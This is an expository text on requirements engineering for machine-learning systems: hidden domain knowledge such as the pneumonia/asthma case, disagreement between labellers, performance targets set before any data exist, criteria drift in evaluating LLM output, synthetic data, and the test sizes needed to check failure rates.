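The project also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and using the rule for that could have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

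An accuracy requirement would not have caught the dangerous rule. Suppose the hospitals had required an AUC of at least 0.85 on patients left out of the training data. Those patients would have come from the same records, in which asthmatic patients had also gone to intensive care, so the rule would have helped the model pass. Correcting it would probably have lowered the score slightly.

The missing information fits in one sentence that a clinician could have said: "When someone with asthma comes in with pneumonia, we send them straight to intensive care." A requirements engineer could have turned it into two requirements:

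- If two patients differ only in whether they have a history of asthma, the model shall not give the asthmatic patient the lower risk.
- The data shall record what care each patient received before the outcome.

A tester can check the first one without knowing who died. For each of the 4,352 patients in the test set that Caruana and colleagues used, the tester runs the model twice, once with asthma in the record and once without, and compares the two predicted risks. However, a model that never receives the asthma entry passes automatically, even though it may still give asthmatic patients a low risk because of related entries, such as wheezing.

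The researchers could have repaired the neural networks by removing the asthma entry, by training them without asthmatic patients, or by recording all asthmatic patients as having died, which would have confused intensive care with death. They decided against the neural networks because nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

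Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same study. The model adds up a separate curve for each characteristic and a few terms for pairs of characteristics, all of which people can inspect. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It too assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate this. A requirement about asthma alone would therefore have been too narrow, and it would have been better to ask the clinicians which patients they treat sooner or more intensively.

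The original project had medical experts, who carefully divided measurements into clinically meaningful ranges for the methods that could not handle continuous values, with ten ranges for age alone. When Caruana and colleagues gave their newer model these ranges instead of the raw measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The experts had therefore put significant effort into a task that a later method could do better from the data. But the data could not show why asthmatic patients survived, and that question came up because a readable rule looked wrong.

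The clinician's sentence also gives the direction of the correction but not its size. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that an expert could set the asthma term to zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, does roughly this by giving asthmatic patients an average risk, and calls the edit conservative because one could argue that their risk is higher. It is hard to find out how much higher, since hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to measure it. Data on the care received would help only partly, because if nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the records contain hardly any who did not, and a model would have to extrapolate from other patients.

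### What "95% correct" means when experts disagree

Nobody disputes which pneumonia patients died, but the label on a medical image is often a doctor's opinion. Suppose two doctors look at the same 100 images, each marks 50 as showing a tumour, and they give the same label to 80 of the images.

| | Doctor B: tumour | Doctor B: no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: tumour | 40 | 10 |
| Doctor A: no tumour | 10 | 40 |

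Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who each marked half of the images at random would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "tumour" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "no tumour", or 0.5 in total, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters most for rare conditions. If each doctor marks only 10 of the 100 images and they still agree on 80, they never marked the same image. Chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. These labels would still meet a requirement for "80% agreement between labellers".

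Now suppose a customer requires a model to be 95% correct on the first set of 100 images. This can mean several things:

- The model matches doctor A on 95 images. That is achievable, but the same model will match doctor B on only 75 to 85.
- The model matches each doctor on 95 images. No model can do this. On the 20 disputed images it can match only one of the two, so it gets at most 80 × 2 + 20 = 180 matches out of 200, an average of 90%.
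- The model is right on 95% of the 80 images on which the doctors agree. It then needs 76 correct answers, and its performance on the disputed images, which are probably the hard ones, does not count.
- The model matches a biopsy in 95 cases. This is the only version about tumours rather than about doctors' opinions. It is also stricter than it looks, because one doctor must be wrong on each disputed image, so the two doctors cannot average more than 90% themselves.

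The label might also come from whichever of the two doctors was on duty. The best possible model would then match all 80 undisputed labels and, on average, half of the other 20. To reach 95%, it would need to match at least 15 of those 20, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A supplier who signed such a requirement would almost certainly fail to meet it, however much they worked on the model.

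A percentage like this is therefore checkable only if the requirement also specifies whose answers count and how to resolve disagreements. A third doctor can break ties, but the project team should keep the original marks so that people can later see where the first two doctors disagreed.

Many of the developers whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed could not measure how consistently people labelled their data, because they lacked the time and the experts. One of them, who used insurers' past decisions on claims, estimated that 10% to 15% of those decisions were wrong. He added that two people may judge the same claim differently and that nobody can go back and correct the records. If his estimate is right, a model that decided every claim correctly would match only 85% to 90% of the recorded decisions.

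Organisations can also settle a disagreement by authority. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, studied 15 months of work on a program that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform. Nobody was responsible for deciding what the themes should be. The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used, mainly because it was official. This gave the labels a fixed reference, and managers report on public policy in the same terms. But citizens write in very different language, so the correct category under the official vocabulary can surprise the person who wrote the proposal.

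### How often projects report these problems

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 developers between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly in fields such as health, farming and credit. They use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further harm, often long after it arises. They found at least one cascade in 92% of the interviews and two or more in 45.3%. For 23 developers (43.4%), at least one cascade came from too little expertise in the field where the system would be used: 4 of the 16 in the United States, 11 of the 23 in India and 8 of the 14 in Africa. Developers typically brought in experts to collect data or to find out why a model was failing, and did not work with them throughout.

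The 92% is not a failure rate, because the definition covers anything from wasted effort to harm to patients. The researchers also recruited partly through personal contacts, and they based the figures on their own reading of what participants said about their projects. The differences between regions are based on only a few people in each, though a plausible reason for them is that the Americans could mostly start from existing data, while most of the others had to collect their own. The researchers spoke only to the developers, so the views of the patrollers, nurses and farmers are second-hand.

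*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a larger survey, with complete answers from 188 practitioners in 25 countries. The answers were collected from January to April 2022. The difficulties practitioners named most often in the requirements phase included unclear goals and trouble understanding the problem and the business domain. They also mentioned customers and domain experts who were unavailable or not engaged. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, including 139 answers on the most critical cause of project failure. The most common answer was trouble understanding the problem.

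Few of these projects seem to have someone whose job is to ask for domain knowledge. About 56% of respondents said that project leads deal with the requirements and 55% named data scientists, but only 11% named requirements engineers. About 17% said that nobody documents the requirements. Alves and colleagues give this last figure a 95% confidence interval of 16.8% to 17.1%, which is far too narrow for 171 answers. The usual formula gives roughly 11% to 23%, but it assumes a random sample, and these respondents came through partner companies and social media.

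When respondents picked the most difficult requirements activities from a list, 67% chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with data, but only 29% chose eliciting and analysing requirements. The low figure for elicitation fits less well with the other results, since people who struggle to understand the domain might be expected to find elicitation hard. Perhaps they think the difficulty lies with the customers and not with their own questions. The survey cannot settle this because most respondents were data scientists, and domain experts might well blame the data scientists' questions instead.

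Two surveys from 2019 had more respondents (278 and 342), but according to Kalinowski and colleagues, they dealt with machine learning engineering in general. A more recent review of 161 empirical papers, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found that developers are beginning to work with domain experts, users and the people who label data, but that friction is frequent.

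In the Brazilian case, Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents, scripts and other records, and then interviewed six people involved. The project had formally recorded only 40% of these requirements and criteria. They count any condition that the system had to meet to be accepted, integrated or used, and 62 of the 95 are criteria for acceptance, evaluation or success, so a narrower definition could give a different share. Another limitation is that the lead author was an engineer on the team and interviewed colleagues. Still, most of the requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration after modelling had begun, when an expert interviewed at the start would no longer have been involved.

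Checklists are a simple way to make sure that someone asks the relevant questions. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) offers one with 59 concerns, grouped under system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. It is meant to support communication among several groups, including domain experts. But the focus group that assessed an early version consisted of three data scientists, two developers and three project leads. Even if the list works for them, it may miss concerns that a nurse or a patroller would have raised.

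### From expert knowledge to a causal graph

A more systematic approach is to draw the experts' knowledge as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, tried this on a Siemens prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. They started from the requirement that the system raise an alarm when the cooling of a motor used indoors is abnormal. The model can use measurements of temperature, vibration and magnetic flux.

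The engineers knew that a mechanical fault makes the motor vibrate, and that a mechanical fault in the fan can also reduce the airflow and cause a cooling fault. Vibration and cooling faults therefore often occur together without either causing the other. If most of the mechanical faults in the training data are broken fan blades, a model may learn that vibration means a cooling fault and raise a false alarm when something unrelated to the fan comes loose. The graph shows this danger as a path of arrows connecting vibration and cooling faults through their common cause. Heyn and colleagues used d-separation, a standard procedure, to work out which variables the model needs to block such misleading paths.

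| What the engineers know | What it means in the graph | Requirement on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical faults cause vibration and can also reduce airflow | Vibration and cooling faults share a cause | Include mechanical faults that cause vibration but no cooling fault |
| The temperature sensor sits outside the motor | The surroundings affect both the cooling and the reading | Include cooling faults at different surrounding temperatures |
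| Sensors pick up disturbances | Noise affects the readings | Include typical sensor noise |

It also follows that the model must accept all three kinds of measurement and must not detect cooling faults from vibration alone. These requirements are much more concrete than "the data shall be representative", and a tester can look for motors in the data that vibrate but cool normally. They still lack numbers, since nobody has said how many such motors are enough.

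The graph also shows which measurements should be unrelated. According to the engineers, vibration does not depend on the temperature of the surroundings. After delivery, software on the running system could track the correlation between the two and raise an alarm if it exceeds a limit. A strong correlation would mean that the engineers were wrong or that conditions had changed, for example because heat had started to cause mechanical faults.

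The proposed test case is less convincing. The graph implies that, for given readings from the three sensors, the model's answer does not depend on the temperature of the surroundings. That is true of any model whose only inputs are those readings, so testing it would reveal nothing about the model. Heyn and colleagues suggest triggering faults at different surrounding temperatures and checking that the detection rate stays the same. This test is sensible but stricter than the graph implies, because a cold room also changes the temperature reading. They also want an additional sensor for the surroundings. If the model uses that sensor, its answer should depend on it, and the independence condition no longer applies.

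The evidence for the method is three workshops in 2022 with two engineers and two researchers. Heyn and colleagues call the method a vision and leave open whether data requirements derived this way make models more robust. They also have no criterion for when a graph contains enough. In the pneumonia case, arrows from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to survival would have led directly to a requirement to record the care patients received, but someone would first have had to mention intensive care. Drawing a graph gives people a reason to ask what else affects survival, which could help when nobody has thought to ask. If experts disagree, the graph at least shows which arrow they disagree about.

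### Language models as a substitute for experts

Asking a language model is much quicker than getting an hour with a clinician. Breaux and Singhal list wider access to domain knowledge as one of the main changes these models bring to software development. Their review covers research on models that suggest follow-up questions during interviews and models that extract requirements from laws, contracts and app reviews. When domain knowledge is already written down, a language model can help a project avoid overlooking something that everyone in the field knows.

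They also point out that language models learn from text, which is unlikely to include needs that nobody has spoken or written down. Studies they cite found that models answer less accurately when the training data contained few relevant documents, and that they make up more on rare topics. Rare topics are less of a problem when a model can search for documents while it answers, which Breaux and Singhal recommend for information too new to be in the training data. Searching does not help with tacit knowledge, however capable the model is, because there is no document to find.

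The pneumonia example would be a misleading test of this, because the story has been in print since at least 2015 and a language model can be expected to reproduce the point about asthma and intensive care. A team building a similar system today would need to know which patients its own hospital treats differently, and that may not be written down anywhere. A model could usefully prompt the team to ask this question, but the answer has to come from people who work at the hospital.

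Wrong answers are also hard to spot. Breaux and Singhal cite research showing that people trust text more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is correct. Requirements engineers who lack domain knowledge need the model more than those who have it, but they are less likely to notice a fluent mistake. A practical compromise is to show the model's draft to an expert, since people can often recognise a wrong statement even if they could not have written the right one. This still takes some of the expert's time, and the expert may also trust a readable draft too easily.

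Language models can also conduct the interviews. In one evaluation that Breaux and Singhal describe, the models made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. But the interviewees were simulated by software agents, so this was a poor test of whether the models can draw out tacit knowledge. A simulated nurse's answers can come only from what the underlying model learned from text and what the experimenters put in the instructions.

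## Setting targets before the data exist

Even when experts are easy to reach and agree, a project often has to commit to a performance target before anyone can know whether a model will meet it. For example, a city might want a program to forward incoming emails to the right department. In January it signs a contract for a program that forwards 95% of them correctly. In the spring, clerks collect old emails and label each with the department that should have received it. In the summer, the supplier trains a model on them and finds that it gets 86% right. More labeled emails might close the gap, or no number of them might be enough, and the city and its supplier signed the contract without knowing which.

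Conventional projects miss targets too, but nobody has to train anything to find out whether a program can refuse expired cards.

Vogelsang and Borg quote the main result of a 2019 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, that requirements engineering was the hardest activity in developing systems with learned components, and that the dominant concern was making decisions with customers. In a conventional project, developers and customers analyse the requirements at the start and inspect the product at the end. Ishikawa and Yoshioka argue that this sequence does not work for systems with learned components because nobody can estimate or guarantee the achievable accuracy beforehand.

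A poster from the institute, NII (2019), describes the survey's method. In June and July 2018, 278 people filled in a web form advertised through research groups, mailing lists and social media. Manufacturing accounted for 31% of them and software companies for 23%. For each of eight activities, respondents chose between answers such as "the old ways of thinking hardly work any more" and "the usual methods will do". If the ranking comes from this question, it shows where familiar methods fail, which is not quite the same as where projects lose the most time or money. The activity was also broader than writing requirements, since it covered all decisions with customers about development and operation.

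*Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (2023) gives a different explanation, reporting that the survey traced most of the difficulties to customers who understood too little or expected too much. The two explanations call for different remedies. Training can help a customer who expects perfection, but neither side can know whether 95% is possible for these emails until someone tries to reach it.

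### What a pilot can predict

A supplier can train a model on a small set of examples first and extrapolate. The error usually falls as the training set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Engineers often describe this with a learning curve of the form

error(*n*) = *a* · *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* sets the scale of the error that more data can remove, and *b* determines how fast that error shrinks. The floor, *c*, is the error that remains however many examples the supplier adds.

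Suppose a pilot for the city gives an error of 20% with 1,000 emails and 14% with 4,000. If *c* is 0, quadrupling the data multiplied the error by 0.7, so 4^(−*b*) = 0.7 and *b* is about 0.26. The number of emails needed to reach 5% is then

*n* = 4,000 × (14 ÷ 5)^(1 ÷ *b*) ≈ 219,000

Labelling 219,000 emails at half a minute each would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one clerk. But if the error floor *c* is 8%, the error above that floor fell from 12 points to 6, so *b* is 0.5. The error with 219,000 emails would then still be 8.8%, and adding more emails would never bring it down to 5%.

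Both curves pass exactly through the two pilot results. The formula has three unknowns and the pilot provides only two numbers, so any floor from 0 up to just under 14% fits.

| Floor *c* | *b* | Error with 16,000 emails | Emails needed for 10% error | Emails needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 9.8% | 15,000 | 219,000 |
| 4% | 0.34 | 10.3% | 18,000 | 3.6 million |
| 8% | 0.50 | 11.0% | 36,000 | never |
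| 12% | 1.00 | 12.5% | never | never |

A third training run with 16,000 emails would help rule out the highest floor. Distinguishing the other three is harder because their predictions lie within 1.2 points of each other and measured error varies by chance. If the pilot used 1,000 test emails, its measured error of 14% could easily be a point too high or too low. With *c* = 0, the 5% target would require 87,000 training emails if the pilot's true error were 13%, and about 800,000 if it were 15%.

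Sometimes the project can estimate part of the floor without training a model. Suppose two clerks label the same few hundred emails independently and disagree on 16% of them. If each label in the full data set comes from whichever clerk was on duty, their disagreement alone puts the floor at 8%, because a model can match only about half of the disputed labels, as with the two doctors. This check takes a few hours, and it would have shown that the 95% target could not be met unless the city first settled which department handles what.

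Extrapolation can work well under good conditions. Companies that train large language models fit similar curves to small training runs and use them to plan much larger ones. But they have many points on the curve, and the text they add is much like the text they started with. They also mostly predict average error over huge amounts of text, which is steadier than performance on one particular task.

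An ordinary project may have only two or three points, and its later data may differ from the pilot data. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations. Eight described models that looked promising on the data provided but did worse in production, where the data were different. Likewise, a learning curve fitted to the city's old emails predicts the error on old emails. If the city introduces a web form and people start writing two-line messages from their phones, the forecast no longer applies.

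### Asking for consent before knowing which data matter

Having to specify data requirements before training can also create a legal problem when the data are personal. A car specialist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed said the law requires him to know what data a model needs before he develops it. He expects to need about 20 out of 100 features (recorded characteristics, such as a car's speed), but he can only find out which 20 by training the model. He therefore asks people for consent to use all 100. The legal department later tells him that collecting the 80 he doesn't use is illegal. If he instead picked 20 features at random, they would include only about four of the ones he needs.

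This is a data scientist's account of what lawyers tell him, and it simplifies the law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, recognises legal grounds other than consent. But relying on another ground would not solve his problem, because the regulation always limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Nobody can check the data requirement "collect only the features the model needs" at the time it applies.

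The company could reduce the problem by first running a pilot. It could ask a few hundred volunteers for all 100 features, train a model, and then ask everyone else only for the useful ones. But volunteers may drive differently from other customers, and a small pilot can miss features whose effect appears only in a large data set. There may also be no single right set of 20 features. A car's speed and its engine speed carry much of the same information, so a model might do equally well with either. A lawyer could reasonably ask why the company needs the more intrusive of two such features.

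People can also withdraw consent after delivery. Another interviewee pointed out that developers cannot easily remove those people's data from a model without retraining it. The retrained model may have a different error rate from the one the customer accepted, so a contract would have to specify whether the supplier must repeat the acceptance test.

### Starting from the product or from the model

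Of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, 13 started from a product, usually an existing one, and derived the model's requirements from it. Another 13 built a model first and shaped the product around it. The remaining two worked on both at once.

One product-first company wanted to automate its production quality control. It hired four data scientists from another company, gave them its own data and set the requirements. One of the data scientists said he had no say in what type of data would make sense. In another product-first organisation, the model team received a spreadsheet with 50 rows. A learning curve is of little use at that size, because even a test on all 50 rows can only measure the error rate in steps of two percentage points.

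Teams that start with the model avoid promising a performance figure before training, but their other requirements tend to come late. An eight-person team building a health product for a government client trained its model first. Its customers were fairly happy with the results but not with the system's look and feel or how it worked. A data scientist on the team complained that there wasn't always a specification of what data the client had or what the client wanted the model to do.

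People also made impossible promises in organisations that started from the model. In one, a project manager wanted to claim that the product had no false positives, and the data scientist objected that this would not work.

Whichever way their organisations started, 19 of the 45 people said that uncertainty about the model made it hard to estimate how long development would take. Some teams ran out of time and deployed models they considered substandard. Nahar and colleagues report fewer problems in the two organisations that developed the product and model in parallel, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. This explanation is plausible, but two organisations are too few to show that this approach works better. The researchers also interviewed no clients, so the study does not show whether clients considered their requests unrealistic.

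A requirement can also become more ambitious once a model exists. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) quotes a practitioner whose team had planned to run a model only when users finished a sentence and clicked "save". The results were so good that the team decided to run it after every new word. This may well have improved the product, but it also changed the model's input. If the good results came from complete sentences, the team would need to test the model again on partial ones.

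### Criteria that change when people see the output

A team using a pre-trained language model can have output on the first day, before it has collected any examples of its own. But it often lacks a clear idea of what counts as good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people partly work this out by looking at what the model produces. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

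The researchers built a tool, EvalGen, that suggests criteria for judging a language model's output and turns them into automatic checks. Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried it for up to 40 minutes each. They started with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to find up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities in each of 100 tweets and describe every entity in one sentence. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that most closely matched their grades.

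Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had required that the entities be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an entity that wasn't one, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were. A third was unsure whether to let the model list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

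Such a change can greatly alter a measured result. Suppose every output lists three entities and each has an 80% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. If all three must be proper nouns, 0.8³ or about 51% of the outputs pass. If at least two must be, about 90% pass. A supplier who had promised 85% would miss the target under the first rule and meet it under the second with the same outputs.

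Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. Nine people doing a short exercise is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Most of them worked on a task that the researchers had chosen, with no customers to satisfy, so they had little reason to think about their criteria in advance. Someone who had spent months on a product might have settled the question about hashtags before opening the tool. However, the participants' criteria changed even though the task was simple and they were experienced.

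*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a later study, also found that people added and refined criteria after reviewing outputs. Some themes became less common at that stage, perhaps because the concrete examples narrowed people's attention. This raises the question of how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. Showing two groups the outputs of different models would help to distinguish these causes. If both groups arrived at the same criteria, they would probably have discovered what they wanted. If each group's criteria suited the model it had seen, customers would have reason to be wary of criteria written while looking at a supplier's prototype.

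*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) tested another evaluation tool, EvalAssist, whose users also changed their criteria step by step. Their final criteria ranged widely, from general guidelines to detailed rules with examples. One suggested reason is that users could not see the instructions the tool gave the AI model that did the grading, so they added their own. Some of the changes may have been attempts to steer the tool rather than changes of mind about what good output is.

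### Pilots, ranges and planned revisions

The most common advice is to run a trial before promising a result. *Machine Learning Software Engineering in Practice* (2019), an industrial case study, recommends checking whether the available data suit the intended solution. Some of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed set aside a fixed period for research at the start of a project. A contract can provide for this with a separate, fixed-price first stage in which the supplier delivers a measured result and a learning curve but does not promise a particular accuracy.

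Many pilots never lead to a production system. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (2024) notes that projects often begin as small proofs of concept and repeats a widely cited figure that 87% never reach production. Nahar and colleagues attribute a similar figure to a 2019 report by the news site VentureBeat. They also cite a lower 2020 estimate from the research firm Gartner that 53% of projects do not get from prototype to production. Neither figure measures how often pilots fail, because a pilot that shows a target is out of reach is useful in saving the customer the cost of the full project.

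A pilot does not settle who bears the remaining risk in a contract. The city's pilot is consistent with both a floor of 0% and one of 8%, so a supplier who signs for 5% on that basis is still taking a risk. A pilot also does not show a regulator what happens under conditions missing from its data.

Replacing the single target with a range, such as "between 5% and 10% error", seems more honest. The range can be either a forecast of what the supplier expects or an obligation. As an obligation, it amounts to "at most 10%", because a supplier who delivers 9.9% has fulfilled it. The 5% figure then matters only if the contract attaches a consequence to it, such as a bonus.

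The customer can often work out the obligatory limit before there are any data. Suppose forwarding an email by hand costs the city €1, clerks hardly ever make mistakes, and a misdirected email costs €10 to put right. Ignoring its own cost, the program saves money if it misdirects fewer than one email in ten. The city therefore needs an error below 10%, and 5% would be welcome but not essential. The pilot also supports this limit much better than it supports the original target. If the floor is 8% or lower, between 15,000 and 36,000 emails should be enough to bring the error down to the 10% limit.

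Some requirements cannot sensibly have a range. One participant in the EvalGen study distinguished criteria that an output may sometimes fail from those that it "must absolutely pass". If a regulator's safety limit allows a 1% error rate and the pilot suggests the system can achieve only 8%, that result does not justify relaxing the limit. The project team has to add a human check, restrict where the system is used, or stop.

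A third remedy is to accept that requirements will change and plan when to change them. *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems* (Ishikawa and Matsuno, 2020) proposes basing requirements on evidence when it is uncertain what a learned component can do. A team could do this by breaking a goal into smaller goals and using experiments to mark each one as proved, denied or unproved. The city might split its goal into emails in the official language, emails in other languages, and scanned letters. If an experiment shows that the model cannot handle scanned letters, the team marks that goal as denied and can send the letters to a clerk, while keeping the other goals.

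The main advantage is that the specification can mark a target as unproved. In an ordinary contract, a guessed target looks the same as a tested one. A diagram on the NII poster makes this distinction for an image recogniser. Experimental results support its reliability on foggy images, while its reliability on other weak points is still marked "open". The poster adds that how a team divides up a goal depends on the implementation and the environment, so the team has to keep monitoring both. Even for a goal marked as proved, the evidence covers only data like those in the experiment.

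The experience report *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (2026) gives some practical support for revising goals and data requirements together. It found that the available data limited how the team could break down its goals, and that the goals in turn determined what data the team needed to collect. This is one team's experience, and it does not show that projects do better when they plan their revisions.

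If a contract allows the target to be revised, a supplier whose model misses it benefits from declaring it unrealistic, and the evidence comes from the supplier's own experiments. The parties would need to agree in advance on when revisions happen, who decides, which limits cannot move, and what happens to the price if they fail to agree. They can also agree on how to measure performance before they set the target. Kuwajima and colleagues want customer and developer to agree on the test data at the start of development, which is possible even while the target is still open. If the criteria are likely to drift, people can revise them on one set of outputs, freeze them, and then grade a new set that neither side has seen.

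A regulator who approved one version of the requirements also needs to know what changed afterwards and why. *MLTEing Models* (2023) criticises two existing tools because they do not connect the evidence they produce to the requirements it is meant to support. Without that connection, an inspector who sees that the specified limit has risen from 5% last year to 10% now cannot tell whether the team raised it because it learned something about the task or because it missed its target.

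### Synthetic data as a stopgap

When real examples are missing, a project can generate synthetic ones. The city could ask a language model to write 10,000 complaints about potholes, parking fines and noisy neighbours. It could use these emails to test the software around the model and to draft instructions for labellers. The clerks could also argue about ambiguous cases before anyone signs a contract, so some of the drift in their criteria would happen early.

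Synthetic data are a poor basis for an accuracy target. A generated complaint about a pothole will probably mention the pothole in the first sentence, while a real one may begin with the writer's bad back and never name the street. Even if the supplier fitted a smooth learning curve to the synthetic emails, the curve would level off at the error rate for synthetic emails, which may differ from the rate for real ones. Data generated from existing records also keep the gaps in those records. Synthetic patient records based on the pneumonia records of the 1990s would reproduce the low death rate among people with asthma without adding any information about intensive care.

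Artificial data can improve a model's overall accuracy but also shift its errors to different kinds of input. The NII poster gives the example of an image recogniser whose accuracy rises from 78% to 82% after its developers artificially enlarge the training data. When accuracy is broken down by attributes such as "red car", the new model has different weak areas, and more of them. The poster gives no details of an experiment, so the example is better read as a warning than as a finding. Under a requirement for 80% overall accuracy, the second model would pass and the first would fail, even if the second had become worse at the cases that matter most to the customer.

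A contract can partly solve this by allowing synthetic data in training but requiring real data for the acceptance test. That works for the city, which receives real emails every day, but not for a carmaker that needs to know how its car reacts to a child running out from behind a bus in heavy snow. There may be hardly any recordings of such an event, and nobody can ethically stage it. A regulator could accept simulated scenes instead, but would first have to decide whether the simulator is realistic enough, and checking that requires real recordings of the same kind of event.

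## How much data it takes to check a number in a requirement

Even a project with many real recordings may have too few to check its target. The requirement "The detector shall miss fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000" has a measure and a limit, but a small test provides little evidence that a detector meets it. Suppose the detector finds all 100 pedestrians in a test. A detector that misses one in 50 would also find all 100 about 13% of the time.

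### The sample behind a failure rate

Let *p* be the failure rate in the requirement, and suppose that test examples fail independently of each other. A component that fails at exactly this rate gets through *n* examples without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test is convincing only if this is unlikely. By convention, testers usually accept a 5% chance and call the result 95% confidence:

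(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For one miss in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 examples. The 95% means that a component with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a component meets the limit.

Some requirements apply to a small group, such as wheelchair users. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in the recordings, a team that collects pictures of pedestrians at random needs about 100 pictures for each one that shows a wheelchair user.

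| Failure rate in the requirement | Examples needed with no failure | Random examples needed if the group is 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 million |

These are all test examples, so they come on top of the training examples that a learning curve helps to estimate.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a detector that meets the requirement. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 examples without a miss. Allowing misses makes the test longer. The same confidence takes about 4,740 examples if one miss is allowed and about 17,000 if ten are. To give the better detector an 80% chance of passing, the parties would need about 19,400 examples and a rule that allows up to 12 misses. They should fix both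 numbers in advance, because a supplier who can keep adding examples until the result looks good has a much better chance of passing with a bad detector.

### Miles without a death

Fatal crashes are so rare that a limit on them is very hard to check. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Ladkin (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online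 discussion among safety engineers, that the report mentions neither of two aerospace predecessors that addressed the problem almost a quarter of a century earlier.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven nearly that far. By June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas.

This is ample data for checking injury rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did this analysis itself and raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

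An independent check gave a similar result. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, but it still had to rely on the mileage that Waymo volunteers.

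A requirement to be "safer than human drivers" is incomplete until it specifies which drivers, which roads and what to count. Kalra and Paddock used a national figure for human drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate is 67 injury crashes over the same distance, but the small difference between the two is not a reliable measure of improvement. The national figure includes motorways, where injuries are rarer per mile, and it counts injured people, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes.

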